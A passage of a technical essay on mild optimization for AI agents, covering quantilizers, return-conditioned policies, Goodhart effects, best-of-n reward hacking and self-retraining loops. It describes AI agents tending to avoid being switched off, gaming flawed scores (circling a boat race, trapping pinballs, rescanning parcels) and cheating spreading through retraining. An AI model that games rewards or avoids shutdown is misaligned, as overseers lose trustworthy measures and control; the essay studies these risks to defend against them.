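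The two agents agree because both rules use only the expected values and ignore which ending is which. Averaged over all six orders, each ending must therefore come up equally often, and two of the three endings require survival. The general theorem covers every rule that depends only on expected values, including one that picks the lowest. Suppose the endings that require the agent to stay active contain n relabelled copies of the endings that don't, and the relabelling leaves the complete set of available options unchanged. Then, among all the ways of reshuffling any assignment of values to endings, those that make the agent more likely to stay active outnumber those that make it less likely by at least n to 1.

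These results apply to the quantilizer only if its trusted distribution gives every option the same probability. A designer would normally use a distribution of human behaviour, which is far from uniform. Suppose an agent can let people switch it off or can reach one of two other endings by staying on, and that people in its position accept the switch-off 99 percent of the time. A quantilizer with q at 0.1 can multiply the remaining 1 percent by at most 10, so it lets people switch it off at least 90 percent of the time, however the designer assigns values to the endings. The same bound holds for a return-conditioned policy that reproduces its slice, with p in place of q.

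The answer for the planner depends on how it breaks ties. If it chooses with equal probability among all options that average 50, its choice depends only on expected values and the theorem applies. A preference for low disordering potential works in the opposite direction, because an agent that people have switched off can't cause disorder.

### How much the counting shows

Turner and Tadepalli limit their theorem to agents that can choose an outcome and bring it about. Picking moves at random is different from picking an outcome at random and pursuing it, and a Pac-Man agent that picks random moves soon runs into a ghost. The agent's competence therefore matters. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the learning method DQN never finds its way out of the first room, so no choice of rewards will make it leave. Turner and Tadepalli expect better methods to show the tendency more strongly,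 though they call this speculation for real-world agents. The results also give no cause for concern when people want the agent to keep itself running, as they might with a robot that makes maps.

The strongest objection is that "most" counts reshuffled versions of an agent's values, which are irrelevant to what the agent does. Thorstad (2026) criticizes the earlier theorem in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* and expects many of the points to apply to its successors. In Thorstad's example, a person can help an old lady across the street, which they value at 1, or rob her, which they value at −100. If blackmail and murder are added to the options, most reshuffled versions of the person's values favour a crime, but the person is hardly more likely to commit one. The same might be true of an agent trained even moderately well on human values.

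Thorstad also describes a way to reverse the counting argument by replacing the single "switched off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most agents will tend to go there. Either this solves the problem, or sensible agents treat Dreamland much like being switched off, in which case counting states is not a good guide to their behaviour.

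This seems right about agents with settled values of their own. It is less reassuring about an agent designed to choose at random from a list, because the number of entries for each kind of behaviour determines how often the agent chooses it. If 1,000 endings reach the agent's level and only one of them allows people to switch it off, it picks that one once in 1,000 times, and this follows without imagining any reshuffled values. If the designer adds 9,000 kinds of sheep-counting to the list, the agent will count sheep 90 percent of the time. The earlier planner that stripped the neighbour's tree more often when the designer listed two ways of stripping it had the same weakness. A distribution learned from people doesn't have this weakness, because listing an option twice only divides its probability between two entries.

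Power in this sense is also less alarming than the word suggests. As Thorstad points out, an agent that puts itself in a better position to save whales is seeking power too. The theorems make it more likely that an agent of the kinds they cover will avoid being switched off, but they don't establish whether it would harm anyone in order to stay on.

### Combining the designs

The table of paint shop agents suggests combining the log with the criterion. The designer can let a planner use the criterion to choose among the ways of reaching the target, as long as no option becomes more than k times as likely as it was in the log. This cap limits the harm a bad criterion can do, while still allowing the planner to improve on what people did.

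With a cap of k, the highest average the planner can reach in the paint shop is 30k − 25, up to the maximum of 50 at k = 2.5. The next table compares two planners that aim for this average. One minimizes variance, and the other has a designer who knows about the river and tells it to dump as little solvent as possible.

| Cap k | Highest average return | Shortcut share, minimizing variance | Shortcut share, minimizing dumping |
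|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35 | 20% | 20% |
| 2.5 | 50 | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 50 | 30% | 10% |
| 4 | 50 | 40% | 0% |
| 10 | 50 | 100% | 0% |

At k = 2.5 only one mix averages 50, so the criterion has no effect and the planner behaves exactly like the quantilizer. With a looser cap, more mixes average 50, so the criterion has more influence, which can help or harm. A designer who trusts the criterion can set k to 4, while one who only hopes that low variance means safe should stay close to 2.5.

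Harms that the designer can name belong in the request itself. Dima and colleagues allow a request to limit the probability of undesired events, so the paint shop's owner could ask for an average of 50 with dumping on at most 5 percent of days. The planner would have to work steadily on at least 95 percent of days, which is 3.2 times as often as people did. If the cap on that ratio is 3, no policy meets both conditions. The planner calculates this before the shop opens, so the owner can decide whether to raise the cap or accept a lower profit.

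A designer with a model that imitates people and a rough model of the world can build something simpler. A program draws an option from the imitation model, estimates its average return with the world model, and discards it unless that average is between 45 and 55. In the paint shop this takes 2.5 draws on average and gives the same mix of options as the quantilizer. The program should also track the share of draws that pass. If an error in the world model led it to reject steady work, only the shortcut would pass, in one draw out of ten, and the agent would take it every day. Stopping the agent and calling for help whenever fewer than, say, 30 percent of draws pass would catch this error.

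In tasks with many steps, the designer has to apply the cap step by step, as with the running product at the closed bridge.

The cap also covers the options that worried Armstrong and Turner. If people in the log rewrote the shop's software into a profit maximizer on one day in a million, a planner with k at 3 does so on at most three days in a million, however well the maximizer would meet the target. If nobody in the log ever did, the planner never does. Both limits depend on the imitation model accurately estimating the tiny probability of such acts.

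## Testing a moderate target when the score is a flawed measure

A cap on amplification limits how often an agent does something, but it doesn't make the score a better measure of what the designer wants. *Goodhart's law* is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what people care about once somebody pursues it hard. Whether asking for a moderate score avoids this problem depends on why the score and the true value differ.

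### Noise in the score

Suppose an essay's score is its true quality plus the grader's error. The two are independent, follow bell curves and vary by the same amount. If we measure both from their averages, an essay that scores g is on average only g/2 better than a typical essay, because quality and luck contributed equally to the score. In general,

average quality at score g = g × (variance of quality) ÷ (variance of quality + variance of error)

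A request for 10 points above average therefore delivers 5, and a request for 30 delivers 15. The smaller request falls short by less but produces a worse essay. With this kind of error, a high target delivers less than requested but isn't dangerous, and a designer who wants essays 5 points above average should ask for 10.

The result changes if some graders are sloppier than others. Suppose careful graders, whose errors vary as much as quality does, marked half of the essays. Sloppy graders, whose errors vary three times as much, marked the other half, and nobody recorded who graded what. Measured in standard deviations of quality, essays that score 2.5 above average are on average 0.64 better than typical. Essays that score 5 above average are only 0.53 better, because sloppy graders marked nearly all of them. A moderate target of 2.5 therefore gives better essays than a target of 5, but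 targets above about 6.4 give better essays than either.

If extreme errors are common enough, there may be no recovery. *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a mathematical post, examines the average true value of outcomes whose score exceeds a threshold, which is equivalent to asking for "at least g". If the error is independent of the true value and has a much heavier tail (extreme errors are much more common than extreme quality), the average true value rises at first as the threshold rises, then falls back to where it started. If the error has a light tail, as a bell curve does, the true value keeps rising with the threshold.

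One commenter objected that falling back to the starting point isn't much of a catastrophe. The reply was that the independence assumption rules out anything worse, and that a model no better aligned than before training is a bad outcome anyway. Another commenter doubted the assumption, because a human expert may judge ordinary proposals well and still be fooled by one written to manipulate the reader, and that kind of error isn't like random noise.

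### Cheating at each return

Suppose workers in a parcel depot earn a point for every scan, and the log holds 1,000 shifts. The depot pays a bonus at 50 points, so some workers on slow shifts rescan parcels until they reach 50. Nobody can sort 120 parcels in a shift, so everyone who scored 120 must have rescanned. For simplicity, assume that workers who rescan sort 20 parcels, whatever their score, and that nobody who scored below 50 rescanned.

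| Request | Matching shifts | Shifts with cheating | Share of cheats | Average points | Parcels really sorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 50 | 150 | 60 | 40% | 50 | 38 |
| Exactly 80 | 100 | 5 | 5% | 80 | 77 |
| Exactly 120 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 120 | 20 |
| At least 50 | 260 | 75 | 29% | 64 | 52 |
| At least 80 | 110 | 15 | 14% | 84 | 72 |

An agent that copies the slice cheats as often as the people in it did. When asked for 50, it cheats in 40 percent of its shifts, compared with 7.5 percent in the whole log, but when asked for 80 it cheats less than people do. The lower target is much worse here, and its gap between points and parcels is four times as large as the gap at 80.

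In the essay example, a lower target always reduces the gap between score and quality when all graders are equally careful. With cheating, a lower target may not help, because the effect depends on how many people cheated to reach each score. Cheats often aim for the score needed to pass, meet a quota or earn a bonus, which tends to be the kind of moderate score a cautious user would ask for. A target just above such a score may be safer than the score itself.

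### Drawing the curve from audited episodes

The designer can't read the share of cheats off the scores, so somebody has to audit episodes.

1. Group the log by return. Use narrow groups around the intended target, and give any quota or pass mark a group of its own.
2. Draw episodes at random within each group. A random sample of 50 shifts from the whole log would miss all ten of the 120-point shifts about 60 percent of the time.
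3. Check each episode against evidence that played no part in the score, such as the number of parcels on the lorry.
4. Plot the share of cheats against the return, with a margin of error, and choose a return where even the upper end of the margin is acceptable.

In the depot, finding 60 cheats in 150 shifts puts the share of cheats between about 32 and 48 percent. Finding 5 in 100 puts it between about 2 and 11 percent. Finding 10 in 10 shows with 95 percent confidence only that the share is above 74 percent, but that is enough to rule out the request.

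If auditors catch only four cheats in five, the designer can divide the observed share of cheating by 0.8. This cannot correct for a kind of cheat that auditors never recognize. The designer should also audit the agent's own shifts at the chosen target, because bad luck can make cheating more common there than in the slice, as at the closed bridge.

An audit of the whole log also gives a limit that holds for every request. Let the *gap* be points minus parcels sorted. Conditioning on a slice multiplies the probability of its episodes by 1/p, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

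average gap in the slice ≤ average gap in the log + (standard deviation of the gap) × √(1/p − 1)

In the depot, the average gap is 3.1 and the standard deviation is 12.7, so any request that matches half of the log has an average gap of at most 15.8, whatever kind of cheating causes it. For "exactly 50" the limit is 33 and the real average gap is 12, and for "exactly 120" they are 130 and 100. A request that matches a large share of the log limits the damage from a flawed score even if nobody knows where the flaws are, but an audit that misses the rare large gaps will underestimate the limit.

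A comment under *When is Goodhart catastrophic* cites a related theorem that Cassidy Laidlaw published in 2025. The theorem bounds the difference between proxy and true reward, given a minimum correlation between them and a maximum chi-squared divergence of the new policy from the reference behaviour. The commenter says the bound will probably help only where the reference behaviour is already capable, since the new policy can't move far from it.

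### When imitation or maximizing has the better guarantee

Taylor's bound on expected harm assumes that hidden costs are never negative. Carey works out which strategy is best when that assumption fails. The designer wants the measured reward plus an unmeasured reward, which may be positive or negative. The designer knows only that the unmeasured reward averages at least −k over people's demonstrations, because people may leave something out of their instructions but usually get it right when they demonstrate the task. Carey compares strategies by their worst average result under this constraint.

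Suppose people average 50 measured points, the best half of their behaviour averages 60, the best single option scores 100, and k is 5.

| Unmeasured reward | Imitate people | Quantilize, q = ½ | Maximize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never above 0 | 45 | 50 | no guarantee |
| Never below −20 | 45 | 40 | 80 |
| Never below −60 | 45 | 0 | 40 |
| No limit either way | 45 | no guarantee | no guarantee |

In the first row, the designer may have missed harms but no benefits. The quantilizer at most doubles people's average loss of 5, so it is guaranteed at least 60 − 10 = 50. The maximizer has no guarantee, because it may pick an option that people rarely chose and that does enormous harm.

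In the second row, no option can carry more than 20 points of hidden harm, so the maximizer is guaranteed at least 80. The quantilizer has a worse guarantee than either imitation or maximizing, because every option in the top half could carry a hidden loss of 20 while every option in the bottom half carries a hidden gain of 10, which would still leave people's average at −5. Carey proves that when the unmeasured reward has a floor but no ceiling, no strategy has a better guarantee than the better of imitation and maximizing. In the third row, the floor is low enough that imitation has the better guarantee.

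If the score can miss harms and benefits of any size, only exact imitation of people has a guarantee. Any other strategy takes some actions more often than people did and others less often. The more frequent actions might hide a huge harm and the less frequent ones an equally huge benefit, which would cancel out in people's average but not in the agent's.

In the first row, an exact or band request that the agent reproduces faithfully has the same protection as the quantilizer, since it makes no episode more than 1/p times as likely. In the last row, neither has a guarantee. A shopping agent probably belongs in the first row, because people buying apples rarely do great good that goes unmeasured. An agent whose actions have large and lasting effects on the world may belong in the last, where the theorems support plain imitation over any request for a return.

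### Carey's three games

Carey tested quantilizers on three games with a deliberately misleading score. In each game, a reinforcement learner maximized the score, an imitator copied all the recorded episodes, and quantilizers copied the highest-scoring fraction of them.

| Game | Recorded episodes | Score given to the agents | What Carey wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | How far to the right the car is | Reach the finish quickly |
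| Hopper, a one-legged robot | 3,835 | How far the robot leans forward | Stay up and move forward |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Points in the game | Points, without trapping the ball between two bumpers |

The maximizers all gamed the score. The car stayed on the right-hand hill without going to the finish, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player left the ball bouncing between the bumpers. The quantilizers achieved better true results than the maximizers in all three games.

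The quantilizers compared less favourably with the imitator. In Hopper, the quantilizer that copied the top 1 percent of episodes did much better than the imitator, while those that copied larger fractions barely improved on it. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. The paper's abstract reports that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks, but this is consistently true only for the maximizing baseline.

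Of the three games, only Video Pinball has a ceiling on the unmeasured reward, so it is where the theory favours quantilizers. But even the in-game score showed no clear trend as Carey narrowed the fraction. The small amount of data probably explains much of this. The top 1 percent is about 38 episodes in Hopper, 9 in Mountain Car and 4 in Video Pinball, and a network can't learn to play pinball well from four games. Hopper's misleading score was also fairly good to select on, because forward lean correlated with real performance among the human players. The experiments therefore support limiting how hard an agent optimizes a bad score, but they are weak evidence that selecting on it beats not selecting at all.

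### Choosing at random among good-looking states

A reward signal may also be wrong only in certain places. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) describe a cleaning robot that gets the maximum reward whenever it stands in the shower, because the water short-circuits its sensor. They prove that an agent can do little to guarantee a good result if the signal could be wrong in any way. The robot would then have to doubt its reward for baking cakes as well as its reward for standing in the shower.

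If only a few states are faulty, choosing at random helps. Their quantilizing agent first visits every state. It then picks one at random from all the states whose observed reward is at least δ, and stays there. The bound on its losses takes a few lines. Suppose there are N states with rewards between 0 and 1, and at most m of them are faulty. Suppose also that good states are plentiful, so that at least (1 − δ)N states pass the threshold. The chance of picking a faulty state is then at most m/((1 − δ)N). In the worst case a faulty state is worth nothing and every other state is worth exactly δ, so

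average true reward ≥ δ × (1 − m/((1 − δ)N))

The best threshold is δ = 1 − √(m/N), and with it the agent falls short of the best possible average by at most 1 − (1 − √(m/N))².

| Faulty states | Best threshold | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.97 | 0.06 |
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.19 |
| 25% | 0.50 | 0.75 |

A higher threshold raises the faulty states' share of the choices, and a lower one admits correctly scored states that have little value. A designer who expects more faults should therefore set a lower target. This formula applies only when the faulty states are a small minority of those that look good, which wasn't true of the depot shifts that scored 50.

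Everitt and colleagues tried the agent on a small grid with one faulty tile, which showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0. The grid had one, two or four good tiles worth 0.9, and all other tiles were worth 0.1. Ordinary Q-learning spent almost all its time on the faulty tile and averaged a true reward of about 0.01 in the grids with one and four good tiles. With four good tiles, the quantilizing agents averaged between 0.67 and 0.77. With only one, they averaged 0.38, 0.13 and 0.05 for thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, so the strictest agent was hardly better than Q-learning. The bound didn't apply to these grids because good tiles were not plentiful.

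The options the agent picks from also matter. If many actions lead to the same faulty state, an agent that picks at random among good-looking actions will nearly always end up there. The same is true of whole policies, so the general version of the agent picks among policies that earn their reward in different states. Everitt and colleagues regard that version as impractical to build, but the warning also applies to return conditioning. A slice may contain dozens of routines that all earned their points from one faulty scanner. Grouping audited episodes by where the points came from will show this more reliably than grouping them by how the shifts looked.

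The example that best suits a moderate request is a boat-racing game in which an agent learned to circle a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly and never finishing the race. Circling scored only about 20 percent more than winning. A quantilizing agent that gave up those extra points could probably choose from a large range of winning routes.

### Asking a language model for a middling label

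Return conditioning is simple to apply to text. A reward model (a network that learns to predict people's ratings) or a person scores the training texts, and a label in front of each text takes the place of the return. Quark, a 2022 method, sorted a model's own samples into groups by reward, gave each group a label, and trained the model on the labeled samples with a penalty for drifting from the original model. It then used the top group's label to generate new text.

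The usual alternative, reinforcement learning from human feedback, pushes the model towards the highest score it can get, even if that means exploiting the raters' biases. Requesting a label that people regularly earn makes the model copy texts that earned it by ordinary means. It also preserves variety, which helps someone choosing among several drafts. However, the learning problem is harder, because the model has to reproduce a whole distribution instead of finding one good answer, and the results are often somewhat worse. The model will still exploit the raters a little, and more so as the requested label becomes more extreme.

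A middling label is a poor choice where answers are simply right or wrong. Suppose 30 percent of a model's answers are correct, and the scores of these correct answers follow a bell curve with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, while the scores of the wrong answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5.

| Score requested | Share of correct answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8% |
| 1 | 33% |
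| 2 | 61% |
| 4 | 75% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 7 | 11% |

The average score over all answers is 0.6, and a user who asks for an answer with that score will usually get a wrong one. The best score to request is about 3.6, well above the score of a typical correct answer. Above 3.6, correct answers become scarce faster than wrong ones because the scores of wrong answers are more spread out.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) found this pattern in real scores. The study used six reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. The problems were mostly in mathematics and programming. Correct answers scored higher on average, but under most of the reward models the scores of wrong answers varied more.

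### Measurements with best-of-n

Most of the evidence on how hard to select comes from *best-of-n* sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. It is a simple substitute for a quantilizer that samples from the top 1/n of answers, and both methods make any given answer at most n times as likely as it was before selection. Raising n is therefore much like making the quantilizer sample from a smaller top fraction.

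The largest of n draws from a bell curve is roughly the mean plus √(2 ln n) standard deviations, so as n grows, the group with the wider spread eventually has the higher maximum. Yano and colleagues solve for the number of draws at which the top score among wrong answers equals the top score among right answers.

n* = exp((difference in means)² ÷ (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²))

With the numbers in the table above, n* is e⁸, or about 3,000. If the wrong answers had a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1.5, n* would be only e², or about 7. Yano and colleagues also built a rule that estimates n* from the scores alone and stops sampling at that number. On problems where accuracy eventually fell, the rule gave better answers than ordinary best-of-n and used fewer samples. On problems where accuracy kept rising, the rule didn't help.

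In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) generated 60,000 answers to one prompt and scored them with a deliberately flawed measure. The score matched true quality except at the very top, where a higher score meant a worse answer. Under best-of-n, which picks the highest-scoring of n answers, true quality rose with n and then fell. Even when only the top 5 percent of scores were wrong, choosing less greedily gave about 10 percent more true reward than best-of-n from about 50 samples onwards. Such a small flaw matters because the highest-scoring of 5 answers falls in the top 5 percent about 23 percent of the time, and the highest-scoring of 50 does so 92 percent of the time. Asking for an answer between the 90th and 95th percentiles would avoid the flaw entirely, whereas asking for one in the top 10 percent would land in the flawed range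 half the time.

Their less greedy method, *soft best-of-n*, draws n answers and then picks one at random, with weights that grow exponentially with the score. The same exponential weighting behaves like a maximizer when applied to a whole log, but here it chooses among only n answers, so the ceiling of n remains. In a second experiment, a large reward model's scores counted as true quality, and small reward models learned from its preferences. Each small model scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Where true quality rose and then fell as selection got stronger, a well-chosen softness reached the peak and avoided the later drop. Where a small model disagreed with the large one throughout, the best setting was no selection.

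To find the right setting, Khalaf and colleagues need true scores for a calibration set, just as the depot needs audited shifts. True quality can change direction more than once as n grows, contrary to their theorem that it either moves in one direction or turns exactly once, whatever the true reward. Suppose the bottom half of answers by score are worth 50, the next 40 percent are worth nothing, the next 9.9 percent are worth 100, and the top 0.1 percent are worth nothing. The highest-scoring of 1, 2, 5 and 5,000 answers is then worth 35, 31, 42 and less than 1 on average, so quality falls, rises and falls again. A designer who stopped at the first fall would miss the higher quality at n = 5, so it is safer to audit the whole range of scores than to search for a single peak.

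Other work reports a similar rise and fall. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites an earlier result by Dubois and colleagues that best-of-n got worse above n = 16 when a quarter of the preference labels were wrong, which is about how often people disagree in real data. Sixteen draws correspond to the top 6 percent. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) calls the rise and fall a common trend and notes that averaging several reward models reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

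The pattern also appears in robots. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested robot models that generate many candidate actions and take the one with the best score for safety and for the task. As the number of candidates grew, the winning scores became more over-optimistic. Softer selection among 75 candidates helped only modestly, and no single setting was best on both measures for every type of scoring error.

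### Whether holding back costs too much

Google DeepMind's safety researchers considered satisficers and quantilizers in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) but didn't recommend them. They accept that gaming a reward takes more optimization than behaving as intended. But they object that weaker optimization restricts an agent's planning and execution on everything it does, and they expect the method to lose too much performance to be worthwhile. They are more hopeful about limiting how far ahead an agent's training rewards extend and adding an overseer's approval of each step. In tests with language-model agents, this combination prevented some kinds of multi-step reward gaming.

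The objection is strong when the score is true quality plus ordinary noise. If scores follow a bell curve, the top half of the log averages 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, and the top hundredth averages 2.7. Suppose half of each gain is real. A cautious user who samples from the top half instead of the top hundredth then gets a smaller gap between score and true quality, but loses true quality equal to almost one standard deviation of the score.

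A comparison that uses the flawed score will always show a loss from asking for less. When the highest scores come mostly from cheating, much of that loss disappears if the comparison uses the real goal instead. Asking for 80 points in the depot instead of 120 lowers the score by 40 points but gets 57 more parcels sorted. Similarly, in the best-of-n results, selecting harder beyond the peak lowered the true quality that the designers wanted.

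The restriction can also vary by task. A designer who has audited the scores can ask for the top result on tasks with a reliable check, such as a proof that a computer can verify, and for a moderate score on tasks where the audit found cheating. DeepMind's researchers note that most of the methods in this part of their paper, apart from short-horizon training with approval, had not been tried in frontier systems, so their judgement on quantilizers is a prediction.

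Problems may remain in practice even if the designer chooses the target well. Each small increase in the target looks like an improvement with no downside, because the score rises and the first few extra cheats are hard to notice. In the depot log nobody scored between 80 and 120, so a manager who raised the target in steps of 5 would have no audited shifts that could reveal a problem until the agent was already cheating.

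## Retraining the agent on its own results

An agent can also drift towards extreme behaviour while the requested return stays the same. Builders often retrain an agent on data that includes its own episodes, and each round changes the behaviour that the agent learns to imitate in the next.

### Why builders do it

A policy that imitates a log can do little better than the best episodes in it. Zheng, Zhang and Grover (2022), in *Online Decision Transformer*, therefore trained a Decision Transformer on recorded data and then continued training it as it played new episodes. Its memory began with the highest-return recorded episodes. In each round, the agent played one new episode, which replaced the oldest in memory, and then trained on the updated memory. They labelled each new episode with the return it earned, not the return they had asked for. They always asked for twice an expert's return,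 and kept the agent's actions somewhat random so that it would try behaviour not in the log.

Similar loops are now common. Russo points to language models, including DeepSeek-R1, that are trained on their own successful answers. In *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) train robots to make espresso, fold laundry and assemble boxes, using demonstrations, human corrections and the robots' own attempts. On some of the hardest tasks, this more than doubled successes per hour.

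Retraining an agent on its own results weakens mildness because the reference behaviour is no longer what people did. In the Online Decision Transformer, the agent's own episodes eventually replace all the recorded ones.

### Three rounds of the top tenth

Suppose a designer trains an agent on the top 10 percent of a log, records new episodes, trains on the top 10 percent of those, and then repeats the recording and training once more. Assume the environment is deterministic, the agent copies its data exactly, and no two kinds of episode have the same return.

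The first round makes each kept episode 10 times as likely. All the agent's new episodes come from the original top tenth, so the best tenth of those is the original top hundredth. After the third round, the agent produces only the top 0.1 percent of what people did, and each of those episodes is 1,000 times as likely as in the original log. A designer who compares each round only with the previous one sees a factor of 10 each time.

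Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) use this arithmetic deliberately in *BOND*. They train a language model to produce directly what best-of-n sampling would have picked, then repeat the process on the new model. M rounds of best-of-n are equivalent to one round with n raised to the power M, so ten rounds of best-of-2 amount to best-of-1,024. In their summarization experiments, the reward levelled off when they imitated only best-of-n of the original model, but with repeated rounds it kept rising and the model kept moving away from the original.

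Repetition also provides more training examples. The top 0.1 percent of 1,000 episodes is a single episode, while three rounds of 1,000 episodes, keeping the top 10 percent each time, provide 100 examples per round. But repetition can't improve the trade-off between score and harm. By Taylor's optimality result, no agent with a cumulative factor of at most 1,000 has a higher average score than one that draws directly from the original top 0.1 percent.

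### A request that stays the same

A fixed request doesn't compound in this way. If the designer asks for "at least 50" in every round, an exact agent in a deterministic environment always meets the request after the first round, so the second round keeps every episode and changes nothing. In the earlier log of 1,000 episodes, the factor stays at 2, whereas asking for the top half of the newest episodes would raise it to 2, 4 and 8 in successive rounds if there were no ties.

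Small random changes can still build up. Suppose 10 of the 500 episodes in a slice contain something harmful. The agent's next 500 episodes might include 7 or 13 harmful ones, and retraining on them teaches the agent the new proportion. After enough rounds the harmful behaviour has either died out or taken over completely. It takes over with a probability of 2 percent, so the average harm stays the same, but an unlucky designer ends up with an agent that does harm in every episode.

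Chance in the environment has a larger effect. Suppose the user asks for exactly 1 in every round of the gambling game. When the agent places the second bet itself, it loses half the time, and the next round drops those losses.

| Policy | Takes the second bet | Chance of earning exactly 1 | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the log | 33% | 50% | −2.17 |
| After 1 round | 33% | 83% | −0.17 |
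| After 2 rounds | 20% | 90% | 0.30 |
| After 3 rounds | 11% | 94% | 0.61 |

Repeated retraining repairs the damage that luck did here, but it also favours whatever hits the target most reliably. In the earlier case, honest shopping yields exactly ten apples nine weeks in ten, and robbing the neighbour's tree always does. After the first round, the agent robs the tree in 2 weeks out of 100. Each further round keeps all the robberies but only nine-tenths of the honest weeks, so the odds of a robbery rise by a ninth. The agent robs the tree in half of its weeks after 37 more rounds, and in 99 weeks out of 100 after 81 more. Retraining gradually turns an agent that resembles the people who got ten apples into one that makes sure it gets ten.

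The agent at the closed bridge reaches this point in one round. It delivers 100 parcels every day, so all its new episodes meet the request. In the newest log p is 1, so the request looks harmless, but the agent still drives round the barrier 100 times as often as people did.

### What the loop maximizes

Russo shows that one version of this loop is a standard maximizer. Suppose the designer takes one small training step on the successful episodes, discards the data, collects new episodes and repeats. Let ρ be the agent's current chance of meeting the request. Filtering removes the failures and makes each success 1/ρ times as common, so the average training step is

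average over all episodes of [success × direction that makes the episode's actions more likely] ÷ ρ

where success is 1 if the episode met the request and 0 otherwise. Without the division by ρ, this is the step taken by REINFORCE, a textbook policy-gradient method, and it points in the direction that raises ρ fastest. Dividing by ρ changes only the length of the step. The designer seems to be copying successes, but is in fact maximizing the probability of success. If the request is for a moderate return, the agent learns to make sure of a moderate return.

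Builders usually take many training steps on each batch, because collecting episodes takes more resources than training. The later steps are not policy-gradient steps, since they pull the agent towards the successes of an older version of itself. The agent probably still ends up at the same policy. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021) prove in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* that repeatedly refitting a policy to its own actions, weighted by the return that followed, leads to the best possible policy if no neural network has to approximate it. If the reward is 1 for meeting the request and 0 otherwise, this weighting keeps only the successes. Russo still lists the convergence of repeated success conditioning as an open question, since nothing forces the agent to explore and it could get stuck on a poor policy.

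### When several requests share one memory

These results assume a single request. Upside-down reinforcement learning trains one network for many requests and pools all the episodes, each labelled with what it achieved. *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2022) proves that training this way can keep the agent from ever reaching the best policy when outcomes depend on chance.

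Their example has two actions and two outcomes. At one of the settings they tested, each action leads to its matching outcome 60 percent of the time and to the other outcome otherwise. The user asks for each outcome half the time. The best policy always takes the matching action, so it succeeds 60 percent of the time. But 40 percent of the episodes that end in the first outcome came from the second action, so the retrained agent takes the wrong action 40 percent of the time. It succeeds 52 percent of the time, and further rounds of retraining don't change that. An agent that starts with the best policy also drops to 52 percent after the first round.

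Pooling especially affects moderate requests, because failed attempts at high returns often end in moderate ones. If the user asks a courier agent for 100 parcels and it crashes after 50, the episode goes into memory as an example of how to deliver 50. The designer can avoid this by keeping only the episodes that achieved what the user asked for. Retraining then runs in a separate loop for each request, and each loop maximizes the chance of meeting its request.

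Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning*, prove that the pooled method finds the best policy in deterministic environments and, under further conditions, comes close in nearly deterministic ones. In other random environments, a tiny change in the transition probabilities can make the success rate jump. They note that the Online Decision Transformer shares this instability.

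### How fast a new trick would spread

Marks argued that bad behaviour would appear slowly enough for people to catch it. In his example, an agent remembers 10,000 episodes and aims for the top 5 percent of them. By chance it discovers a way to cheat that scores higher than anything before. The other 499 episodes in the top 5 percent are honest, so an agent that models its memory well should cheat about once in 500 episodes, rather than suddenly cheating every time.

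This is right about the first step, but the number of cheats grows exponentially. With n cheats in memory, the next episode is a cheat with probability n/500. The table shows how the number grows on average if each new episode replaces an old honest one and the agent always fits its memory exactly.

| New episodes since the first cheat | Cheats in memory | Chance that the next episode is a cheat |
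|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 7 | 1.5% |
| 2,000 | 55 | 11% |
| 3,000 | 403 | 81% |
| 3,110 | 500 | 100% |

A reviewer who reads one new episode in 100 has only a 42 percent chance of seeing a cheat within the first 2,000 episodes. By 3,000 episodes the chance is 98 percent, but by then the agent is cheating most of the time. If the designer had asked for a fixed band of ordinary scores, the cheat's score would have fallen outside the band and the cheat would never have spread.

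A commenter thought that the change could be immediate. If scores cluster around 100 and one episode scores 10,000, a model might revise its estimate of the whole range and put the 95th percentile close to 10,000. Marks replied that a program calculates the percentile from the stored episodes, so the model's estimate doesn't matter. That answers the objection for the agent he had in mind, but not for the Online Decision Transformer. Zheng and colleagues asked it for twice an expert's return, and a cheat might be the only episode in memory that came close.

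Marks also expected that an agent retrained for long enough could come to treat cheating and deception as normal. He warned that bad behaviour could appear suddenly, because its action probabilities might differ so little from those of good behaviour.

He proposed experiments to find out. One would train agents on human play in small grid worlds, where people never take a harmful shortcut, and then measure how much retraining it takes for the shortcut to appear. Another would check whether an agent finds a known bug in the Atari game Qbert that gives unlimited points. Nobody appears to have published either test.

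Researchers have done more work on his other question, whether such agents can compete on score. Yan, Schwing and Wang (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Gradients as Vitamin for Online Finetuning Decision Transformers*, found that the Online Decision Transformer struggles to improve when its first data are poor. In their toy task, the agent picks a number between −1 and 1. The reward peaks at 0, but the data contain only numbers near the two ends, and asking for a higher return doesn't help the agent find the peak. They solved this by also training the agent towards actions with a higher estimated value. Luo and Zhu (2026), in *Online Finetuning Decision Transformers with Pure RL Gradients*, dropped imitation from the practice phase and beat the earlier methods. Builders who want the highest scores therefore have a reason to abandon imitation, which would also remove the protection it provides.

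### How much human data is enough

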